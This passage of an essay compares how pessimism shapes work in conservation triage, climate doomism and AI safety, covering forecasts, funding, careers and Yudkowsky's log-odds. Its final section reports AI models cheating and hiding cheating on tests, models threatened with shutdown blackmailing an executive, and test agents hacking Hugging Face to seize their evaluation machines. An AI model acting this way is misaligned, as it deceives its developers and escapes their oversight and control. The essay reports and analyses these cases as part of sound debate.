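Supporters of triage point out that somebody always chooses which species get money, with or without a formula. Briggs (2009) argues that agencies should aim to recover as many species as possible for each dollar. According to Brazill-Boast and colleagues, governments that do not rank projects tend to spend on popular animals or the most threatened species, regardless of the chance of success. Under its earlier system, New South Wales carried out every priority action for only 49 species between 2007 and 2011. Under the new system, it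 planned to carry out all the critical actions for more than 300 between 2017 and 2021. The team acknowledges that the formula does not explain all of the difference, because the state had also committed A$100 million to the programme by then.

The gain in numbers depends partly on which species people are willing to count equally. Joseph and colleagues compared 32 projects and found that the same budget would fund 16 if all species had equal weight, but only 11 if species valued for their distinctiveness had priority. The formula shows how many fewer projects would be funded, but it cannot determine whether favouring distinctive species is worth that loss.

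Some critics say that experts' guesses are too subjective for a ranking to mean much. The New South Wales team tested this by running the calculation 10,500 times with slightly different numbers. A project's rank varied over 60 of the 368 places on average, and over about 80 in the middle of the list. The team then sorted the projects into five broad bands and used the bands as one consideration among several. This is a sensible way to use rough numbers, although in doing so the team conceded a good part of the criticism.

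Another objection is that triage treats the budget as fixed. Zoos and private charities paid for much of the condor programme, and people who give money to save a condor might not give it to save a marsh. Pitelka's comparison works best for the $750,000 that came from the federal government, which could have spent it elsewhere. But Brazill-Boast and colleagues take the A$100 million as evidence that a transparent list of priorities appeals to politicians. If they are right, ranking species may increase the budget rather than give politicians an excuse to keep it small.

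The state's first 300 projects would cost about A$4.94 million a year, close to what the condor programme spent in 2007. The comparison needs care, because most of the species were plants that live in a few small places and are cheap to look after. Experts also gave the average project on the full list only a 27% chance of success, so the money would probably have secured far fewer than 300 species, though probably still many more than one.

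### The rescues people remember

When conservationists argue against giving up, they mention the condor, the whooping crane and the white rhino, but rarely *Partula turgida*. Successful rescues leave living animals to photograph and display, and staff who can tell the story. Failed ones may leave only a short note in a journal, and some probably leave no record.

The resulting bias could be large. Suppose conservationists make 40 last-minute rescue attempts, of which eight succeed, and journalists cover six of the successes and four of the failures. Someone who reads all ten stories would conclude that such rescues work 60% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. In the example with two projects, a reader would fund the difficult rescue if they used 60% as S, but not if they used 20%.

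A public register would help conservationists check their estimates. They would enter every rescue before it began, with its cost and their estimate of S, and record the result whether it succeeded or failed. After some decades they could check whether about one in five of the species they had given a 20% chance had survived. With such a register, Pitelka and DeSante could have compared the condor with similar cases instead of arguing from one species.

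But the register would contain only species that somebody had tried to save, so it would miss any others that would have recovered with help. If conservationists attempted the more promising rescues, the register's success rate would also overstate the chances of saving the species they had written off. People learn of a Romeo error when a birdwatcher happens to find the bird alive, as Timmins did on Cebu. If the last flowerpeckers had died in 1985, the error in Rabor's list would probably have gone unnoticed.

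## Climate doomism and the campaigns for optimism

In *Deep Adaptation* (2018), Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria in England, concluded that climate change would soon cause societies to collapse, and invited readers to reconsider their work and lives. People downloaded the paper more than 450,000 times in two years. It influenced the protest movement Extinction Rebellion, some of whose scientist members Finnerty studied.

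Critics call Bendell's position doomism and say it weakens people's will to act. In conservation, the campaigns Ocean Optimism and Conservation Optimism try to strengthen that will by publicising successes. Critics and campaigners both assume that what people hear about the future affects how much they do.

### Why Bendell expects collapse

Bendell worked on corporate sustainability and, as he says himself, is not a climate scientist. For this paper he reviewed climate science for the first time since 1994. He thought the IPCC had underestimated the pace of change, so he also used recent data from research institutes and forecasts by individual scientists.

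Bendell's argument relied on feedbacks, in which warming causes changes that produce more warming. When Arctic sea ice melts, for example, the darker water beneath it absorbs more sunlight. Bendell cited the Arctic researcher Peter Wadhams, who expected an ice-free summer within a few years and thought that losing the ice would add half as much warming as people's carbon dioxide causes. Bendell also feared that warmer seas could release methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from frozen deposits under the Arctic Ocean. If such feedbacks had taken over, cutting emissions would no longer be enough to control the climate. Harvests would fail, and hunger, disease and war would reach rich countries too.

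In 2018 Bendell called the collapse inevitable. In the edition he revised in 2020, he wrote that he had not proved this, and that collapse was "likely, inevitable or already unfolding". He still thought that collapse was inevitable, catastrophe probable and human extinction possible. He also remarked that people, including himself, choose among such forecasts partly by which story they can live with.

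Bendell thinks it is too late to save present societies, but he believes action can still make a worthwhile difference. He thinks preparation could reduce conflict and suffering, and he wrote that work on cutting emissions was "more critical than ever". A thorough doomist would consider both useless. But Bendell's critics say he also wrote that there was no "effective" response to the crisis, and many readers could have concluded that action was useless.

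### What he advises people to do

Bendell recommends four kinds of preparation, each with a question for people to discuss. He added the last one after the first edition.

| Aim | Question | What it could involve |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | What do we most want to keep, and how? | Surviving without losing the values and behaviour people care about |
| Relinquishment | What should we let go of to avoid making matters worse? | Leaving coastlines, closing vulnerable industrial sites |
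| Restoration | What could we bring back to help us? | Rewilding land, eating food in season |
| Reconciliation | With whom and what should we make peace? | Facing death and loss without acting from panic |

Bendell suggests that researchers ask how each paper they read could help people cope with collapse, and says they may no longer want to engage with papers that offer little help. He says some may have to leave their job or even their career. He himself took unpaid leave, stopped studying corporate sustainability, and turned to subjects such as local currencies. He wanted others to study how small communities could make drugs like aspirin, and how to secure nuclear sites while a society is collapsing.

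Little of this work depends on collapse being inevitable. A plan for securing nuclear sites could be worth having even if the chance of collapse were 5%. Certainty matters when researchers decide whether to abandon prevention, which makes sense only if attempts at it have almost no chance of working.

### The scientific reply

Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, scientists who supported Extinction Rebellion and civil disobedience, criticised Bendell in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (2020). They agreed that some form of collapse was plausible without enormous efforts by governments, but denied that it was inevitable.

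They first disputed the feedbacks. An ice-free Arctic summer would add about 0.15 to 0.2 °C to global warming, and about half of that warming had already occurred. The figure Bendell took from Wadhams comes to about 0.4 °C, which would require the Arctic to be free of ice all year. Wadhams had also predicted ice-free summers by 2018, which did not happen.

Reviews of methane research had found that a catastrophic release from the seabed was unlikely this century, partly because microbes consume much of the gas before it reaches the air. Arctic permafrost and seabed deposits released about 2 to 10 million tonnes of methane a year, while fossil fuels released about 100 million, so people still controlled most of the warming.

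Nicholas and colleagues also accused Bendell of treating "non-linear" as meaning "unstoppable". A child's growth is non-linear, and someone who extrapolated from a newborn's first months might expect an 80-year-old to be 100 feet tall. Climate models include many non-linear processes but have still predicted past warming fairly well.

Even if Bendell had been right about the climate, he would have needed to explain how warming destroys a society. Nicholas and colleagues found little explanation beyond frightening descriptions and a scenario from Guy McPherson, in which collapse makes nuclear power stations melt down and humanity dies out. McPherson is a retired ecologist who had predicted in 2008 that civilisation would end by 2018. The other objections do not depend on him, and the complaint about him is only partly fair, since the 2020 edition attributes the scenario to other people and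 Bendell says he does not currently agree with them.

They also thought Bendell's message was bad for the movement. If collapse were certain, protesting against governments that were about to fall would make no sense. They cited a survey of 50,000 people in which those who believed climate change was unstoppable were less likely to take action or support climate policies. But they granted that some people found the message a relief, because it resolved the tension between how bad things seemed and how little anyone was doing.

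### Bendell's answer

Bendell had already invited criticism from the climate scientists Gavin Schmidt and Wolfgang Knorr, and he responded to it that February in a blog post, *The worst argument to try to win* (Bendell, 2020). Thirteen days after the July critique, he issued his revised edition. In it, he wrote that Wadhams's figure applies once the Arctic has no ice for an entire year, and that some scientists expect less warming.

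In openDemocracy's *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, Bendell wrote that Nicholas and colleagues had misrepresented him 26 times. He denied claiming that large amounts of methane were already escaping from the Arctic seabed, and pointed out that he had supported cutting emissions. He also objected that they had treated Deep Adaptation as a single paper, when it had become a movement with thousands of members in its online forum. Some members thought collapse was inevitable and others did not.

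These corrections moderate his position, but they do not provide the missing evidence that collapse is inevitable. In this article he called the expectation of collapse "debatable but plausible", which is much closer to the view of Nicholas and colleagues.

His reply about motivation is better. He suggested that critics who fear bad news may themselves need to expect success to stay motivated, whereas others do what they think is right whether or not it will work. The expectancy-value model does not account for such people. A nurse who stays with dying patients out of duty does not leave when their chances of survival fall from 5% to 1%, although the model predicts that her motivation should drop by four-fifths. Nobody knows how many climate activists or scientists are motivated in this way.

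Bendell also offered evidence that bleak forecasts do not discourage people. He cited an initial study in which people who anticipated collapse were more likely to lead in their communities. He also reported that his own mature students became more creative, not apathetic, when he asked them to consider collapse inevitable. The students' reaction is weak evidence, since Bendell was both their teacher and the observer, and he had taken care to give them company and support. He says this support matters, and that he turned down television stations and major publishers in 2018 because their audiences would have heard the forecast without it.

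The dispute over evidence may have missed what draws people to Deep Adaptation. *Deep adaptation its critics a question of reality* (2020), by a scholar of religion, describes it as a spiritual movement. A corrected methane figure may not persuade someone to leave a group they joined to share grief. But people have also changed their life plans because of the forecast, so its accuracy still matters to them. In *Staying Curious During Collapse*, Bendell complains that people were still using the 2020 critique to dismiss his work in 2024.

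### People who think it is too late

The survey of 50,000 people supports the view that doomists do less, but it does not show that doomism is the reason. Someone who does not want to pay higher fuel taxes may find it convenient to believe that taxes can no longer help.

Doomists are also a minority. *Closing the concern-action gap through relational climate conversations* reports that 12% of Americans think it is too late to act on climate change. If 20% of other people wrote to a politician about the climate but only 10% of doomists did, 18.8% of the public would write. Ending doomism entirely would raise this to 20%, adding about one letter-writer for every 16.

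Far more people are alarmed about climate change but do little. By the same account, 8% of Americans are alarmed and very active, 11% are alarmed and willing to act but rarely do, and 5% are alarmed but unsure whether they would take part. The willing group is almost as large as the group of all doomists. Many people in the willing group may need an invitation more than a better forecast, as Dablander and colleagues concluded about scientists.

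Distress is also easily mistaken for indifference. *From eco-consciousness to apathy* describes a questionnaire that measures doom, apathy and withdrawal separately. Neither doom nor apathy was associated with positive feelings, but apathy may come from indifference or scepticism about climate change. People who scored high on withdrawal, meaning they avoided the subject, tended to be more upset about climate change and to have more favourable attitudes to the environment. If someone stops reading climate news, a campaigner cannot tell from this alone whether that person cares too little or is overwhelmed.

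Researchers disagree about whether activists need hope. According to *Prioritizing adaptation and mitigation in the climate movement*, Roser-Renouf and colleagues argue that people campaign for emissions cuts only if they think the cuts can work. Cassegård and Thörn note that some activists find hope by accepting loss, though their stories can sound defeatist at first. Both may be right about different activists, because someone who has lost hope of preventing a disaster can still hope to help people through it.

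### What bleak messages do

Experiments are better than surveys at showing cause and effect. The largest, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Climate experts and other researchers proposed the interventions, one of which aimed to make people feel negative emotions about climate change. The team measured four outcomes, including a task in which people had to make an effort to get trees planted.

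| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making climate change seem less distant | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6% |
| Intention to share information | Producing negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Effort on the tree-planting task | None | None |

Several interventions made people plant fewer trees. Most of the gains on the other outcomes came from people who were not sceptical about climate change, and the effects varied with people's initial beliefs.

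The bleak intervention made people most willing to share information, but it did not make them put more effort into planting trees. Sharing a post takes much less effort, so a campaign that counted only shares would overestimate its success. The result also suggests that gloomy stories may be common partly because they spread more easily than other stories, whether or not they lead to action.

None of this measures the effect of doomism. A message can frighten people about floods and still tell them that cutting emissions would make floods less severe. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same forecast, then tell some people that it was too late to change the outcome and others how much each cut in emissions would help.

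The kind of negative emotion may also matter. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* reports a survey of about 420 people, who rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment. People who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while those who felt more dread supported them less. A message that caused both could have little overall effect. The researchers did not induce these emotions, so something else about the fearful people could explain their support.

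Emotions predicted effort no better in this study than in the 63-country experiment. Together with gender, the ten emotions explained about 1% of the variation in people's performance on a task that stood in for climate action, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

### The case for good news

Marine scientists began Ocean Optimism in 2014 as a hashtag for sharing conservation successes, and Conservation Optimism does the same for nature in general. Swaisgood and Sheppard similarly complain that conservationists leave out recoveries such as the white rhino's. Someone who hears only about losses may conclude that conservation never works and stop supporting projects that do work.

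The most common objection is that good news makes people complacent. Whether it does should depend on what people learn from it about the effect of conservation work. Suppose a donor thinks a conservation project would raise a species' chance of survival from 10% to 20%. The last two rows show what she might believe after reading each of two success stories about similar species.

| What the donor has read | Chance with the project | Chance without it | Difference the project makes |
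|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| "Wardens stopped the poaching and numbers recovered" | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| "Numbers are recovering" | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

Both stories make her equally optimistic about the species if the project goes ahead, but the first gives her a much better reason to donate, because the second makes the project look almost unnecessary. A report that there are now about 600 condors could similarly make readers complacent, but probably not if it added that the wild flock would shrink without birds from zoos.

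Bendell makes a different objection, that good news often has nothing to do with the bad news it is supposed to balance. He compares sharing such news to discussing a shipping line's progress on health and safety with the captain of the sinking Titanic. This is a fair criticism of some success stories, since people can learn very little from a bird's recovery on one island about whether coral reefs will survive 2.7 °C of warming. It does not apply to a story about a reef that has recovered from the kind of damage scientists expect elsewhere.

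He also points out that environmental organisations need to look effective. He worked for the conservation charity WWF when it wanted all the UK's imported wood products to come from sustainable forests by 1995. He says that the aim then became "well-managed" forests by 2000, and that WWF later quietly dropped the targets. Nicholas and colleagues found the argument about incentives compelling in WWF's case, though they knew of no conclusive evidence and noted that WWF had issued many dire warnings about wildlife. Charities may have reasons to publicise disasters that need money and successes that show they spend it well, and to say less about projects that failed.

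A campaign could answer both objections by saying what would have happened without the work and reporting failures alongside successes. That would make it less cheerful and perhaps less popular.

### From the public to researchers

No study seems to have examined whether the optimism campaigns have changed how hard conservationists work or how long they stay in the field. Pienkowski proposed an experiment with weekly texts for charity staff, which would test something very similar to these campaigns.

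Results from the public are a poor substitute for results from researchers, who would already know most of what the messages contain. An IPCC author who expects 2.7 °C of warming has read far worse than any experimenter is likely to show her, so another frightening paragraph, or a success story she has already heard, may have no effect on her. A reader new to the subject could respond much more strongly.

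Most of the outcomes also differ from researchers' work. Sharing information is a small part of a scientist's job, and policy support is an opinion. The tree-planting task is more relevant because it required effort, but it lasted minutes, while a research career lasts decades and brings a salary, colleagues and a reputation. A bleak message that had no effect on the task could still discourage someone over ten years.

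Unlike most members of the public, researchers also need forecasts to choose what to study. Bendell says that when he submitted his paper to a journal on sustainability accounting, a reviewer asked him not to dishearten readers with the claim that collapse was inevitable. A much stronger objection was that the evidence did not support the claim. If it had, a journal that removed the claim to protect morale would have left other researchers trying to prevent an inevitable collapse.

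## How AI safety differs in timelines, funding and visible progress

Most climate scientists and conservationists who expect failure will live with that expectation for decades. A prediction of 2.7 °C of warming usually refers to 2100, and New South Wales plans its species projects over 50 years. Some AI safety researchers think the events that decide whether their field succeeds could happen in 2027.

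AI safety is much smaller than climate science and conservation biology, has different funding sources, and has no agreed way to measure its progress. Some of its researchers expect either success or total disaster, with little in between.

### Forecasts for advanced AI

Some of the shortest forecasts come from a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose members think progress will speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term marks the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

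In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a report on Anthropic, a leading AI company. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because its own AI models were helping. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the boldest version of their model had put the chance of an effect this large by November at less than 4%.

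Kokotajlo and his colleagues now all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. A company with such a system would do better using only AI researchers than using the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by the end of 2028, so his median date is now at least a year earlier.

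Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. The survey asked about AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

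Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039. Kokotajlo's group estimates a 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats the top experts before 2028. That is arguably a harder test, though it has no limit on cost.

The panel answered in April and May, about six months before METR's report, and one of its short-term predictions soon looked too low. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

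However, tests may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. The newsletter writer Zvi takes a position in between in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

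Expecting a short timeline is different from expecting failure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo's group forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. This is like a climate projection that assumes governments do nothing more about emissions. Someone could accept the forecast and still expect people to slow AI down. But people who expect short timelines often expect failure too. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast as they can. He thinks the chance would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

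### What a short horizon does to a career

There seems to be no survey of how these forecasts affect the training or health of AI safety researchers, but some effects follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a student can take either a one-year course or a five-year doctorate, and will contribute nothing until she finishes. She plans to retire in 40 years and thinks there is a fixed chance each year that advances in AI will end her opportunity to help. The last column shows how much more the doctorate must let her achieve per working year to be the better choice.

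| Yearly chance that her opportunity ends | Working years she can expect after the course | Working years she can expect after the doctorate | Yearly output the doctorate must give her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26.7 | 22.9 | 1.2 times as much |
| 20% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 times as much |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.06 | 16 times as much |

The panel's 20% chance by 2039 works out to slightly under 2% a year, while the forecast from Kokotajlo's group is close to 50% a year. If the arrival of such AI would leave her nothing to do, a doctorate is easy to justify on the panel's forecast and almost impossible to justify on the group's. Doctoral students also do useful research before they graduate, so the doctorate is more attractive than the table suggests.

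A student who thinks the two views equally likely should lean towards the slow one. The doctorate is then worthwhile if it makes her only about 1.2 times as productive, because nearly all her expected working years are in the slow scenario. This assumes that a year's work is worth the same in both. If governments and companies make the decisions that matter most in the next two years, a year's work now could be worth many times as much as one in 2040. Zvi thinks people should reject any plan that needs more time than the fast forecasts allow, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

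Short timelines can also make overwork look reasonable, because they give researchers a date to work toward, which overworked conservationists rarely have. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had fought hardest when he thought humanity's chance of survival was around 50%, and had knowingly burned himself out to some degree. He said he was now trying a little less hard, because nobody can work at full strength forever. Someone who works 70 hours a week to be ready for a crisis in 2027 may be exhausted by 2029 if the crisis has not come, and forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later.

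Short timelines may also keep people in the field. An AI safety researcher might tolerate a miserable job for another year if she thinks that year is decisive, whereas a conservationist who expects twenty more years of decline has more reason to leave now. Kokotajlo is still working, though Mother Jones quotes him as feeling "scared, sad, and angry" about his new forecast.

### Yudkowsky's log-odds

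Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post offered researchers a way to keep working when they think they will almost certainly fail. He published it on April Fools' Day under a joke title, but the argument was serious. He thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was so close to 0% that doubling it would still leave it close to 0%. He therefore proposed that people who wanted to feel they were achieving something make improving the log-odds of survival their goal.

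The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Log-odds are the logarithm of this ratio, and if the logarithm is to base 2, the unit is called a bit:

log-odds = log₂ (p / (1 − p))

where p is the chance of survival. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1/99 to 2/98, a factor of 2.02, which is about 1.01 bits. Raising it from 50% to 51% changes the odds by a factor of 1.04, which is only about 0.06 bits. Each adds one percentage point, but the step from 1% to 2% earns nearly 18 times as much credit.

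Yudkowsky chose the log-odds scale because he thinks the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as people do more good work. The curve is almost flat at the bottom and steep in the middle, so researchers who start from a very bad position can make real progress while barely changing the chance of survival. On the log-odds scale the curve becomes a straight line, so equal progress counts equally wherever researchers start.

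Log-odds are a good measure of how much work people have done but a poor measure of its benefit, because one bit of progress raises the chance of survival by very different amounts depending on the starting odds.

| Starting chance of survival | Chance after one bit of progress | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |

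A researcher choosing between AI safety and another field should look at the last column, which shows her marginal effect. If she goes by bits alone, she will rate a project that moves the chance from 0.01% to 0.02% as highly as one that moves it from 50% to about 67%. Yudkowsky seems to recognise this, since he said effort matters most where the curve is steep. His scale is more useful for someone who has already decided to stay and needs a goal she can reach. The manager who made sure each member of a conservation team did one thing every year to be proud of was meeting a similar need.

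He also argued that small improvements might matter more than they seem to. His pessimism could be mistaken, and if some unexpected hope appeared, people who had kept preparing would be able to use it.

Yudkowsky warned against inventing hope. Some people reason that they might as well assume a favourable fact, since everyone is doomed if it is false. He objected that people who do this once tend to do it again. Someone who assumes three independent facts, each with a 30% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has less than a 3% chance of being real. He also opposed lying to keep people's spirits up, because others would then have no reason to believe the liars when hope appeared.

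The birder Rich Stallcup asked conservationists to leave the condors alone and let them die with dignity. For Yudkowsky, dignity comes from trying to prevent the death, and fighting a little longer earns a little more of it. By his measure, capturing the condors would have added dignity if it improved their odds, even though Stallcup thought a captive condor had already lost what mattered.

Many people doubt that the phrase helps anyone keep working. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts Yudkowsky's premises for the sake of argument, including the aim of maximising log-odds, but finds the framing demotivating. He suggests playing to one's "outs", a term from card games for the few cards that could still win the game for a losing player. Readers of Yudkowsky's post were divided. One said that aiming for dignity felt the same as giving up, while another said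 the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. These few comments do not show which reaction was more common.

### Whether AI harms come in degrees

After the world misses a climate target, scientists can still work to prevent the next tenth of a degree of warming, and a biologist who fails to save one species can try to save another. Yudkowsky believes AI safety researchers would have no such second chance.

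Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, written around the time of the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, argues that most AI harms increase gradually. More capable AI may bring more spam, automated crime and job losses, with no point at which it suddenly turns from safe to disastrous. The article makes one big exception, for the level of capability at which AI could escape human control. But governments cannot use that threshold as a target because nobody knows where it lies.

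*Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner who began reading about AI in 2026, discusses the 1.5 °C target, which campaigners used to hold governments accountable but many people came to see as a cliff edge. When 2024 passed 1.5 °C, campaigners had to explain hastily that they had not lost and that every fraction of a degree still mattered. The writer suspects that people who argue about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work) are creating a similar cliff edge.

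If harms come in degrees, researchers can prepare for AI as well as try to control it. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, who argue for "societal adaptation" to advanced AI because controlling which systems companies build becomes harder as the number of developers grows. The campaigner wonders whether AI safety researchers are neglecting this work, as climate researchers once neglected adaptation to warming.

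This worry matters only if some bad outcomes leave people with something to protect. Even very alarmed researchers describe such outcomes. Christiano, quoted in Mother Jones, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. Better defences could reduce the harm from either, and the survivors would still need to prevent the next disaster.

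Both positions could be right about different dangers. A researcher might think that AI-assisted crime comes in degrees but that losing control of AI does not. She would have good reason to keep working after a cyberattack, but would have to admit that some failures would leave her nothing to do. A survey that asked only for her overall chance of failure would not show this difference, just as the climate surveys did not show the difference between pessimism about targets and doomism.

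### Staff, money and employers

AI safety is a much smaller field than climate science or conservation biology. In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time at technical AI safety research organisations, and about 500 worked at AI policy, governance and advocacy organisations. These rough estimates omit many people who do relevant work elsewhere, such as in university departments that do not use the label "AI safety". Britain alone has about 18,000 conservation professionals, over 16 times the combined estimate for AI safety worldwide.

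Climate scientists are harder to count, but they publish about 50,000 papers a year. If each paper had four authors and each author worked on two papers a year, there would be about 100,000 climate scientists.

A similar estimate for AI safety in 2022 came to about 400 people, so the field seems to have nearly tripled in the three years after Yudkowsky's post. Some of the apparent growth may come from a more thorough search for organisations in 2025. Pessimism did not stop people from joining, but public interest in AI also surged after ChatGPT's release. Nobody knows how many more would have joined if prominent researchers had been more hopeful.

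If the estimates are right, at least 700 of the 1,100 people joined after 2022, so most researchers in AI safety have had little time to become disappointed. Fast growth could also hide departures. If 100 of the original 400 had left in despair, 800 new people would still have brought the field to 1,100.

The world spends about $24.3 billion a year on protected areas. There seems to be no comparable total for AI safety, but if each of the field's 1,100 people cost $250,000 a year to employ, the total would be $275 million, about 1% as much. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) makes a similar contrast with the "hundreds of billions of dollars" spent on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. That money pays mostly for things like wind farms and solar panels, so it is a poor measure of research funding.

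AI safety also has different sources of funding. Governments run many of the main climate laboratories, so these laboratories are vulnerable to policy changes such as the American dismissals in 2025. Many AI safety groups depend on private donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the commitments one research organisation received in 2025, mainly from a few donors that included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Governments also employ some AI safety staff, including at Britain's AI Security Institute. In climate science and conservation biology, funders' expectations seem to influence research topics more than scientists' forecasts do. Funders could have even more influence in AI safety, because one large donor who decided that technical research was hopeless could affect several groups at once.

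Pessimism can also change an organisation's priorities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had concentrated on the technical problem, but in 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably have a higher priority than research. This looks like the move from research to advocacy that some climate scientists have made, except that Yudkowsky thinks the research failed too.

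AI companies also employ safety researchers. In 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta employed roughly 90 of the technical safety staff, or about one in seven, though outsiders have to guess at the number and it may be much higher. Conservation has no close parallel. A timber company may hire an ecologist, but conservation biologists don't depend on timber companies for access to forests the way AI safety researchers often depend on AI companies for access to the most advanced models.

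This dependence can affect the evidence as well as the researchers. Mother Jones reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, but needed Anthropic's permission to study its work, and that Anthropic decided which data to keep secret. One of METR's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy so that staff who receive such an offer must withdraw from the project.

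Researchers employed by a company may also find it harder to criticise what it builds. Rose Abramoff lost her job at a national laboratory after a protest about climate policy, and an AI researcher who protested against her own employer's product might expect worse. But people with ties to a company do sometimes speak out. Christiano publicly called for immediate action on the danger while serving on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking only for himself.

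Company jobs may make it easier to study why people leave AI safety than why they leave conservation, where pessimism and insecure work are hard to separate. The commercial AI boom that shortens some people's timelines also creates jobs. If well-paid pessimists still left more often than well-paid optimists, insecure work would be an unlikely explanation.

However, researchers would have to decide what counts as leaving the field. A conservationist who joins a bank has plainly left conservation, but a safety researcher who moves from a charity to Anthropic may do the same research with better equipment or may end up making AI more capable, and which one she is doing might not be clear from her job title.

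### How anyone would know that the work is succeeding

Conservationists can count condors. Chatonsky points out that climate scientists have thermometers, satellites and ice cores. They can see that projected warming is well below what many once feared, although the projection rose slightly in 2026. People who disagree about government policy can usually agree on these numbers.

Second Thoughts describes success in AI safety as either hard to see, such as a slightly better understanding of how a neural network behaves, or negative, such as another year without a disaster. Years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk of disaster is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. The chance of five years without a disaster is 90% if the risk is 2% and 59% if it is 10%. After five such years, she should raise her belief in the lower risk only from 50%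 to about 60%.

Researchers can also test AI systems directly, but the tests are hard to interpret. Christiano says that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 tests and the developers catch 90. After they train it not to cheat, it cheats in 80 tests but hides this so well that they catch only 20. Measured cheating has fallen by 78%, although the model cheats only 20% less.

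The opposite error is also possible, because better tests can uncover problems that were always there. Chatonsky recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic placed 16 leading AI models in a simulated company and threatened them with shutdown. Most of them tried to blackmail the executive responsible. The discovery made the situation look worse even though the models had not changed, just as the list of threatened species can grow when biologists survey a forest for the first time.

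The most discussed evidence of 2026 is also open to different interpretations. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks this went almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for full control. *Notes from the other existential risk* mentions a milder account, in which the hack was only a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. The attack happened in both accounts, but they have different implications for how such systems would behave in ordinary use.

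Some experts are more optimistic about the technical problem. Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, as saying that five years earlier he had thought solving misalignment would take brilliant new insights. He now thinks about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would together remove much of the problem. Yet Dahlgren reports that he also puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40%. If Shlegeris is right, much of the danger comes from people failing to use methods they already have, which would make an alignment researcher's position closer to a climate scientist's than Yudkowsky thinks. Lifland and colleagues are less optimistic about companies' readiness, writing that companies are "not on track" to align a Superhuman AI Researcher.

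AI systems could also do some of the alignment research, and the METR report suggests that they already speed up AI research at Anthropic. But METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. If nobody can specify a good test of alignment, AI systems may help less with safety than with making AI more capable, and researchers could not easily tell how much help they were getting.

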